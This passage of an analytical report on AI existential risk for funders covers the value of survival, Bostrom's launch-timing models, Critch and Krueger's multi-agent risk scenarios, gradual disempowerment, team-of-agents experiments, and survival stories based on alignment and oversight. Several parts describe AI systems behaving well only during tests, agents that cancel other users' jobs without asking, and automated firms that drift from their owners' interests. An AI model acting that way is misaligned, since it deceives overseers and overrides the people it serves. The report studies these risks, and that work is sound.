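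Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and that the average surviving future is 10 per cent as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best. Raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points brings this to 9 per cent, while raising average quality by ten points brings it to 16 per cent. Each point of quality adds eight times as much expected value as a point of survival, so it could be almost eight times as hard to gain and still be the better use of effort. If the average surviving future were 80 per cent as good as the best, a point of either would add the same amount.

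The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good the future will be if humanity only survives. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill says it will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. Nobody can measure that fraction. He concedes that the future's quality is probably harder to influence than survival, and claims only that the two deserve priority of roughly the same order.

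*Beyond Existential Risk* examines reasons to think that the future's value depends almost entirely on survival. The rule would be right if futures fell into two clusters, near-best and near-worthless, because the only useful thing to do would then be to make the good cluster more likely. Two clusters could form if any society wise enough to survive gradually worked out what was good and pursued it. But an immortal dictator, whether human or AI, might learn what is good and not care. Two clusters could also form if there were a low limit on how good a future can be and most surviving societies reached it. However, there is probably no similar limit on how bad a future can be, so the result would be a long tail of terrible futures instead.

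A harder problem is that one way of using resources may be vastly better than all the others, so that a civilisation either adopts it or achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill answers that different groups may end up with different parts of space, and that a group holding a star system could probably defend it for a very long time. If groups that use their resources well hold a third of the stars, the future is about a third as good as it could be, and any other fraction is also possible.

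This answer works best if there are only a few groups. With many thousands, the good and bad choices would largely average out, and most surviving futures would be worth about the same. Nobody could then do much to change the average, so reaching the division would again be what mattered. The argument still refutes the claim that only existential risk matters in the long run, but it does not show that funders should move money away from survival.

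*How to Make the Future Better* lists many other uses for the money, though MacAskill says he has not vetted the list deeply and expects part of it to prove misguided. It includes rules and technical safeguards against small groups using AI to seize power, and restrictions on claiming resources in space. He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless somebody renews them. Governments did something similar when they created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

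The list also leads MacAskill to give research on value alignment (giving an AI system good values of its own) more weight than someone concerned only with survival would. Leaders will probably rely on AI advice, and a system with good character could push back against a bad plan. Even if such a system took power, it might leave people in charge of Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of space.

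A fund that already supports work to prevent permanent dictatorship will pay for some of these projects without adopting MacAskill's view. Adopting it would add projects that do not prevent a catastrophe, such as work on space law and the legal status of AI systems.

### A danger that comes back every century

Bostrom's trade also assumes that a civilisation that survives the present danger will go on to have most of its future. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this assumption makes the arithmetic wrong. In the podcast interview *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, he discusses the mistake of ignoring background risk, the danger that will still exist in later centuries whatever people do in this one.

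A simple model shows how much this matters. Let every century that humanity survives be worth one unit, and let the risk of extinction be r in each of them. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4 centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later risks unchanged, raises that to 5. If r is 1 per cent, the same change raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. Removing a whole century's risk of extinction is more than any funder could hope to do, yet in this model it adds just one century of human life in both cases. That is a great deal by ordinary standards, but far less than 10³⁸ lives.

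The model also implies that reducing this century's risk is less valuable if later centuries are dangerous too, because the expected future is shorter. People who think the world is very dangerous tend to think the opposite, that reducing the danger is especially valuable. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth 0.01 / r centuries, which is five years if the risk stays at 20 per cent and a hundred years if it stays at 1 per cent.

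Growth weakens this result but does not eliminate it. A civilisation spreading in all directions at a steady speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. Suppose, then, that the second century is worth 8 times as much as the first, the third 27 times as much, and so on. With a constant 20 per cent risk in each century, removing this century's danger is worth about 600 times as much as the first century.

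The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, the future is worth 8,000 centuries. Removing this century's risk adds another 2,000, so each percentage point of reduction is worth 100 centuries. Bostrom's figure requires an even safer future. To have even a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would have to keep its average risk below about one in two million per century.

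There are reasons to hope that the risk will fall steeply. Ord notes that independent settlements around many stars would make a civilisation much harder to destroy, and a well-aligned superintelligence might help prevent wars and engineered plagues. But he also expects that war and ideology could spread between settlements while they remain in contact. Anyone who justifies a grant by the size of the light cone relies on a forecast that the danger will almost disappear and never return. Thorstad is right that this forecast needs its own argument.

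### If somebody else would fill the space

The loss would also be smaller if other civilisations used the resources that humanity left behind. If they settled 80 per cent of the space our descendants could have reached, and did 90 per cent as much good with it as our descendants would have, they would make up for 72 per cent of the value lost through human extinction, leaving a net loss of 28 per cent.

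Bostrom noted part of this problem in a 2003 footnote, where he explains that the larger the region one considers, the less certain it is that nobody else will have got there first. He adds that the Virgo Supercluster is big enough to make his point. On Ord's figures, any civilisation now within 33 billion light years could in principle reach some of the places we could.

Astronomers have seen no sign of alien civilisations, but this is weaker evidence against them than it appears. A civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive shortly after the first light from its expansion, leaving almost no time to notice it coming. The numbers are guesswork, and so is any view on whether aliens would do anything good.

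If the argument holds, it changes which catastrophes are worst. Human extinction by an engineered virus would leave space free for other civilisations, whereas an AI system that killed everyone and then spread through the galaxies, doing nothing of value, would deprive them of it. On this view, alignment would keep most of its importance, and preventing extinction from other causes would lose some.

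### One percentage point, counted in living people

On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it kills people and ruins their plans, but leaving the galaxies empty harms nobody. Bostrom also considered this view. If nobody now alive lives to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years from each living person, a loss he placed in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

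Critch holds that existential safety requires neither longtermism nor effective altruism, the movement that tries to find which uses of money and careers do the most good. The expected harm is large even counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, which supports his view. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as the world now has from all causes in 16 months. If each person loses 40 years, that is 3.3 billion years of life.

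This gives a funder a standard that doesn't depend on the far future. In 2021 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that about $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 82 million lives would cost $410 billion. A grant of $10 million would match bed nets in expected lives saved if it reduced the probability of extinction by about one in four million. The reduction would have to be somewhat larger if the funder counted years of life instead of lives, because malaria mostly kills young children, who would otherwise have had more than 40 years left.

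The weakness of this comparison is that researchers have tested bed nets in large trials, while nobody can measure a one-in-four-million change in the chance of extinction. But longtermists have the same difficulty, because counting more of the future raises the value of success without helping anyone judge whether a project will succeed.

Some priorities do change when only living people count. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everybody. To a longtermist, going from 99 to 100 per cent is much worse than going from zero to 99, because it ends the human future. To someone who counts only living people, it adds 82 million deaths to more than 8 billion. On that view, bunkers and seed stores that would let a few survivors rebuild are a much lower priority, and preventing a disaster that would kill a billion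 people is nearly as urgent, per death, as preventing extinction.

Research on keeping AI systems under control can be justified whether or not we count future generations, because those systems might kill people who are alive now. Work on governing distant star systems is much harder to justify to someone who will die before anyone gets there.

### How long the living should wait

How much of the future one counts makes the largest difference to the question of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only existing people matter. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

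His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, better medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. This figure is the break-even point for life expectancy in a now-or-never choice, and Bostrom does not recommend running such a risk. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

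In practice people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, and that people go on dying at the usual rate in the meantime. The best delay is

t = (1 / r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, or 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

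| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety improves very slowly, it is often better to launch at once, because many people would die during a delay that made the launch only slightly safer. When safety improves very quickly, a short delay is enough. Long delays make sense when the rate of progress is between these extremes, or when the starting risk is very high.

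In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth more than 10 million years of delay. In the 2026 model, the same cut is worth about five months of delay when the risk is small. It adds 14 years to the average person's life expectancy, which is 1 per cent of 1,400. Each year of waiting takes away about 34 years, because one person in 40 dies during that year and misses those 1,400 years.

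Bostrom has not renounced the earlier argument. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to cover the impersonal case for minimising existential risk as well, but left it out because of length. He adds that the best timing, all things considered, depends on factors he does not cover.

People who care less about the distant years of their own lives should be willing to wait longer for a launch, and so should those who would refuse to risk the years they have for a chance of many more. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and people whose lives are hard have less to lose.

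Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and would like to reach 65, is not persuaded. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Years of life also may not capture what living people want. Bostrom acknowledges that old people care about their grandchildren, but thinks this roughly cancels out because young people care about their grandparents too. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die, even if they have never heard of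 longtermism, and a model of their own life expectancy doesn't include that wish.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. If such people control the technology, better safety methods may persuade them to launch sooner, at a risk that they find acceptable but someone counting future generations would not. Spreading those methods might then fail to reduce existential risk.

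A funder can leave the light cone out of its definition of existential safety and still support most of the same research. But before it funds work on pausing or slowing AI, it has to decide whose future to count. The length of delay worth accepting for one percentage point of safety differs by a factor of more than 20 million depending on whether the funder counts the light cone.

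## Whether solving alignment would be enough

Critch's main argument for a category broader than alignment is that alignment research mostly studies one person with one AI system, while human survival will depend on how large numbers of people and AI systems affect one another. In his view, getting each system to do what its own user wants would not be enough. He granted in his 2020 post that studying a single pair is a good first step, but he thought alignment researchers were repeating a habit of earlier AI researchers, who built more capable systems as a step towards safe applications and left the safety for later.

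### From one user to many

Critch and Krueger classify delegation to AI by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved, in that order. In "single/single" delegation, one person gives a task to one AI system, such as a translation app. "Single/multi" means one person with several systems, "multi/single" means several people sharing one system, and "multi/multi" means many of both. A stock market full of rival firms' trading programs is multi/multi. An institution can count as one person if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat them as one.

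They expect any success in single/single delegation to turn into multi/multi delegation soon. Outsiders will want a share in controlling a powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, while other research groups try to build the same thing. Language models have since followed this course, with several companies selling rival systems of similar ability.

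Whether anyone needs to prepare for this depends on how well people would coordinate without special preparation. For the optimistic view, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. For the pessimistic view, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to cause one of the most dramatic events in financial history. They don't predict which view will prove right, and conclude only that it is wise to think about multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world needs solutions. This conclusion is hard to dispute, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend on such work.

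### Nine scenarios

Critch and Krueger worry about unstoppable, Earth-changing AI, which they call prepotent. Such an AI need not be superintelligent, just as a virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. They name three abilities that might each be enough to make an AI prepotent: doing science and engineering better than the world's best experts combined, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people can respond, and persuading whole nations to give up control.

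Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI would probably be fatal unless people worked hard to make it safe. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, drinkable water and complex food, while machines already operate under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would remove something people cannot live without. The argument treats an AI system rather like a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But developers do not pick systems at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety.

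The first tier of scenarios in "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" contains five ways in which misaligned prepotent AI could come into use. The second contains four social conditions that make those five more likely. The last column of the table, added for this report, is a rough judgement of how much would change if developers could reliably get a system to try to do what its user wants.

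| Scenario | What happens | Would reliable alignment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | | |
| Uncoordinated development | No single team is responsible. One group's system acquires a missing ability from an algorithm that another group has published. | Partly |
| Unrecognised prepotence | The developers do not realise how powerful the system is, or will become. | Partly, because an aligned system would not hide its abilities |
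| Unrecognised misalignment | The developers know that the system is powerful but wrongly believe that it is safe. | Yes |
| Involuntary deployment | The developers know the danger, but the system gets out, somebody steals it, or a member of the team releases it by accident. | It would prevent escapes but not thefts |
| Voluntary deployment | Somebody releases the system out of indifference, malice or confusion. | No |
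| **Tier 2** | | |
| Unsafe race | Competing teams neglect safety to get ahead. | Only if alignment costs them little |
| Economic displacement | AI-run companies trade with one another until people have nothing left to bargain with. | Disputed |
| Human enfeeblement | People lose physical and mental abilities because machines do everything, and then mismanage dangerous technology. | Probably not |
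| Impaired discussion | Alarmism, party politics, secrecy or an association with science fiction keeps people from discussing the risk sensibly. | No |

The most obvious gap is that solving alignment might not stop people from deploying a dangerous system on purpose. If a terrorist group obtains a system with perfect intent alignment, the system will try to do what the terrorists want. A system with good values of its own might refuse, so whether solving alignment is enough depends partly on which kind of alignment researchers have solved.

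### A million chances to fail

Critch also has a numerical argument. Suppose that people carry out some AI-related operation a million times, which he calls a modest number given the size of the world's population, and that a single failure could cause human extinction. If the operations are independent and each is safe with probability p, the chance that all of them are safe is p multiplied by itself a million times. For that to be even 55 per cent,

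p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

So each operation must be about 99.99994 per cent likely to be safe, which allows roughly one failure in 1.7 million operations. If each operation is 99.9999 per cent likely to be safe, the chance that all million are safe drops to 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, it is less than one in 10⁴³.

The result depends heavily on the operations being independent, meaning that the success or failure of one does not change the odds for the others. Copies of one AI model are not independent. If a single model did everything, and all its operations succeeded or failed together, a 55 per cent chance of safety for one operation would give the same chance for all of them. If the work were shared among ten independent models, each of whose operations succeeded or failed together, each model would need a 94.2 per cent chance of safety to give 55 per cent overall. If no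 two failures coincided, each operation would need a 99.999955 per cent chance, which is only slightly stricter than Critch's figure, so his calculation is close to the worst case.

One can avoid assuming independence by using the probability that each operation is safe given that all the earlier ones were. Critch's requirement then applies to the geometric mean of these probabilities. It is less daunting than it sounds, because after 100,000 successes with the same model, people would have good reason to expect the next operation to succeed too. This would not hold if conditions changed along the way, as Critch expects them to.

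Correlation is a separate danger because copies of a model can all make the same mistake at once. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that AI agents running on the same model tended to react in the same way to a forecast about other drivers, and so stayed off the emptier road. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and none of the agents did. The effect depended on the message, and some groups of identical agents stayed close to an even split when they received only a simple tip.

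Critch's second version of the argument covers harms that add up, such as pollution. If a million operations must do less than 100 units of damage in total, they must do less than 0.0001 units each on average. (His post gives 0.00001, apparently by mistake.) This version is more robust than the first because the total is a sum, so it doesn't matter whether the operations are independent. A user may never notice this kind of harm, since each operation can serve its user well while doing a little damage to everyone else.

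### What Krueger adds

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger gives three further reasons not to equate solving alignment with preventing a catastrophe. The first is assurance, which he treats as a separate problem. When a company calls its model aligned, he says, it means the model seems aligned to the people who work there, who have no convincing proof. Their checks may also stop working as systems get smarter, because a clever system could behave well only during tests. Companies also plan to have AI build its successors, which could work so differently that today's methods no longer apply.

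No AI system has ever been perfectly aligned, so Krueger thinks the useful question is how aligned a system needs to be. Nobody knows the answer, but it must depend on what people let the system do. A user can correct a translation app or stop using it. But if people give an agent lasting control over something important and its values differ slightly from theirs, they may not be able to take that control back. For a similar reason, Critch objects to calling systems simply "aligned" or "misaligned". He would rather treat alignment as a matter of degree, because a tiny shortfall can matter when repeated a million times.

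Somebody also has to choose whose intentions or values a system serves. Krueger fears that competition will determine the choice, and that AI systems will inherit the selfishness and short-sightedness of the people and organisations that own them. A small group might also stage a coup using AI systems that are loyal to it.

A defender of alignment could answer the first two points by definition. If "solving alignment" includes knowing that it has been solved, then assurance is part of the solution. If it means making systems aligned enough for any use, then imperfection is no longer an objection. The choice of whose values to serve is harder to settle by definition, because even if a system is aligned with "humanity as a whole", somebody has to decide what that means when people disagree.

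### Losing control slowly

This last problem is central to gradual disempowerment, an idea Krueger developed with Jan Kulveit and other colleagues in a 2025 paper. His summary in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* is that AI systems might end up aligned with institutions such as companies, which fundamentally care about profit and not people.

Institutions now have practical reasons to keep people reasonably content. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work, generate the taxable income and fight the wars, those reasons weaken. Most people could end up with no influence over how the world is run, even if each company that replaces its staff is making a sensible decision and each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

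Critch and Krueger described a similar process in 2020, under the heading of economic displacement. Autonomous companies might start in finance or manufacturing and move into mining, oil and forestry, until they could supply all their own needs. People would then have nothing to offer in trade, and the companies' waste and use of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable. No one would be responsible for preventing this, because no one would have designed the machine economy as a whole.

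Critch expanded on this in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or system is the cause. In one, companies appoint AI chief executives. As Critch explained in the discussion that followed, each board at first meets regularly to check that its AI is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board gives them up to keep pace with its rivals. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. The automated companies end up trading mostly with one another and eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

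Critch calls such patterns "robust agent-agnostic processes" because they do not depend much on which agents carry out which parts. Wars and economies are his most obvious examples. Replacing a reckless chief executive with a careful one would not end the process, because a less careful company would take over the business.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates "decisive" from "accumulative" routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superintelligence that aims to make paper clips and removes people because they might switch it off. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh lists six kinds of harm that could build up this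 way: unaccountable systems, unfair decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political, economic or environmental instability.

Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it doesn't require a final shock. People could lose all their influence while the economy kept growing. The distinction matters to funders because making society more resilient might prevent a collapse without restoring people's influence.

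Solving intent alignment would do little about several of the harms on Kasirzadeh's list, because a surveillance system or a propaganda campaign can do exactly what its owner wants. It is harder to say whether these harms would ever add up to an existential catastrophe. Societies repair damage, so the harms would have to build up faster than people could fix them, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies. The argument makes this accumulative route to catastrophe credible enough to study, but does not show that it is likely.

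### The case for alignment

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied to both of Critch's posts. He began with the direct argument for alignment work: AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. This is less likely if developers can better control what their systems try to do. Christiano could not see which part of this argument Critch rejected.

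Christiano's reply to the story about the AI chief executives is stronger still, because it challenges the claim that they are aligned at all. He argues that an AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. The systems in the story know they could do much better for their owners but do not care. They keep the directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what the directors really want, which Christiano considers a central example of the misalignment that researchers are trying to prevent.

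He also doubted that competition would force companies to abandon people. Keeping humans alive and well would take only a tiny share of a rich machine economy's resources, so a company that did so would hardly fall behind. Critch agreed about the long run, but he thought that ruthless companies would have a larger advantage early on, when everyone was growing fast, which might be enough for them to take over.

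Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that a handful of governments have the economic and military power to force a slowdown, and that they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would tell leaders that they and everyone else in their countries were about to die. Shulman expected leaders to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than as they have to climate change. He thought reasonably effective alignment between one person and one system would remove well over half of the risk.

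Rohin Shah, who reviewed Critch's posts in his newsletter on alignment research, reached a similar conclusion with less certainty. He had put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10 per cent if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra, mainly because he thought companies already have strong incentives to prevent such failures. He was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope with the remaining risks.

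None of them claimed that alignment would solve everything. Christiano called improving institutions one of the most important things anyone can do to make the world better, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it or that the work would look much like AI research. On this view, the problems left after alignment are largely political, and people would have far better advice for dealing with them than they have now.

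That requires a lot of the advisers, who would have to be far-sighted as well as loyal, and of the people they advise. One participant in the discussion imagined two governments whose AI systems are loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems recommend automatic threats, the leaders trust them because they have done well at other tasks, and a crisis turns into a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman answered that an AI system good enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons ought to be able to forecast such a disaster. It is reasonable to expect this of a superintelligence, but people may hand over important decisions before they have one.

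Even a perfect forecast may not be enough. Fishing crews can know that they are destroying the fish stock they depend on and still keep fishing, because a crew that stops alone loses its income without saving the fish. The crews need an enforceable agreement. Aligned AI could help them draft one, as Christiano pointed out, but they would still have to accept it.

### Where the two sides differ

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, offered a useful way to compare these positions. She distinguished the growth of AI capability from progress on two kinds of alignment: "atomic" alignment, which gets one system to serve one user, and "social" alignment, which gets all AI systems together to serve society. The outcome depends on which kinds keep up with capability.

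| Atomic alignment keeps up? | Social alignment keeps up? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing of value |
| Yes | No | A small group takes absolute power, or factions go to war |
| Yes | Yes | AI serves humanity as a whole |

The best use of effort depends on how fast each kind of alignment would advance anyway, how difficult it is, and whether one has to come first. It also depends on how bad life would be for everyone outside the small group in the middle row. If their lives would be tolerable, preventing the first outcome matters more.

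Critch expects atomic alignment to advance quickly because companies want products that do what people ask. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. He also worries that progress on alignment will speed up deployment. Christiano expects the companies to stop too soon, because customers and boards will be satisfied with systems that only appear to do a good job. Shah is less worried than Critch about the social side. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus, and she thought it plausible that aligned systems could work out how to cooperate.

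Critch's own story, in which automated companies use up the oxygen, does not fit any row of the table. The middle row does not fit because a small group wins there, and nobody wins in Critch's story. Christiano would put the story in the first row, because he thinks systems that let their owners die were never aligned. Critch would add another row, in which each system is aligned well enough to satisfy its owner but competition still ruins everyone. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a system must do to count as aligned.

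The remaining disagreement is about probabilities. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until it caused human extinction, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system. Anyone who accepts those figures has good reason to support work on how many actors interact. Shah's estimate of 10 per cent for failures of intent alignment is a reason to support work on intent alignment instead. These are personal estimates that nobody has a way to test.

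Critch and Shah did agree that the stories require both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, and that preventing either would make the stories much less plausible. If they are right, a funder can support whichever kind of work would make more progress with the money, without deciding which failure is the real cause. Supporting some of both gives protection in case one kind of work fails.

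### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can now test part of Critch's argument, because companies already use AI agents in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and limiting costs. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

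Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, and most teams caught fewer cases than a single agent did. More capable models did not reliably make safer teams. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles that were popular but not false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

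In the sepsis task, teams seem to have done worse than single agents mainly because of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would let patients die, and try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher on average, but the difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues took those three behaviours into account. The explanation worked less well for the news task. It also relies on an AI model that read the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements.

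Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The best fix was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. A critic of Critch could say that such an easy fix shows that the problem is small, though Critch could reply that somebody had to know the team needed it.

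These teams had one shared goal and, in effect, one user, so the study is about single/multi delegation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to multi/multi delegation by giving each user a separate agent. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where the users' requests competed for a limited resource, such as a computing budget or appointments at a full clinic. For comparison, a single agent served all the users.

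The separate agents did worse in all four settings. When up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible total, against 64 per cent for the single agent. As the groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without asking. Those runs usually scored higher overall, so a good result for the group could still involve treating some users badly.

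Other failures were more mundane. When the agents arranged group meals and trips, one user had a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Somebody had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before the message arrived. Of the runs that had failed with Opus 5, 73 per cent succeeded when orders were blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 per cent when the runs were simply repeated. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent.

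Both studies support Critch's point that good behaviour in a single agent does not automatically carry over to a group. They provide much less evidence about extinction. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks where a worse safety score also meant a better business score. Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured how much the group got done. Christiano could also argue that an agent that sees patients will die and does nothing is not well aligned, or that these models are very different from the advisers he has in mind.

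The repairs are harder to apply to the cases that worry Critch most. A company can put one agent in charge of safety, and a clinic can rewrite its agents' instructions, but rival companies and governments have no common manager who could do either. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise on their own don't always have a team lead available. A more direct test would give the agents to users who really compete with each other, let each agent warn its own user about a shared disaster, and see whether the users then reach any agreement.

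## Combining alignment, governance and strategy in one plan

Alignment alone may not keep people alive, so a funder needs a way to compare it with the alternatives and to see how they affect one another. In *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal Philosophy of AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the futures in which humanity survives and ask what each would require.

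### Four ways to survive

One argument that AI will destroy humanity has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject at least one premise, and there are two main ways to reject each.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What it makes worth funding |
|---|---|---|---|
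| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so nobody can build AI powerful enough to destroy us | Money and talent keep improving AI | Work on smaller harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such AI | Each developer gains by carrying on, whatever the others do | Efforts to turn accidents into support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that spare us | AI systems and people compete for resources and control | Alignment research, and treating AI systems well |
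| Oversight | People detect and disable any system that would destroy us | Small chances of failure add up over thousands of years | Monitoring, lie detectors for AI, shutdown switches |

This scheme defines survival fairly broadly. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice as failures, but they count a world governed by AI systems as survival if people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Under a programme that counts a permanent loss of political control as an existential catastrophe, some of these survival stories would be failures, and the estimated risk would be higher.

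The alignment story requires less of an AI system than many alignment researchers do. The system need not share human values as long as it has no reason to destroy us. It might pursue only obscure mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this situation would last, because a company whose AI left would build another that it could use.

A ban on advanced AI would have to last for thousands of years, and someone would have to decide what it covers. If it allows today's systems and forbids more powerful ones, the boundary will be blurry. Forbidding all machine learning, or even programming languages, would be clearer but would mean giving up far more. Enforcement could at least start with the special chips that large models need, which are scarce and very hard to make.

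As with Critch's million operations, a small risk of oversight failing becomes a large one if it is repeated often enough. AI could help improve the safety tools, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new capabilities to outpace those tools from time to time. Over thousands of years, one such period might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The technical plateau now looks like the weakest of the four. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, reports that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The science may still turn out to be too hard, but it would be rash to rely on that in a plan.

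### Putting a number on doom

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Humanity dies only if every layer fails, so they multiply four probabilities:

P(doom) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T, C) × P(O | T, C, A)

The letters stand for the failure of the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and the vertical bar means "given that". For example, P(A | T, C) is the chance that alignment fails in a world where powerful AI is possible and nobody has banned it. The paper works through several imaginary forecasters' estimates of each layer's chance of success if the earlier layers have failed.

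| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

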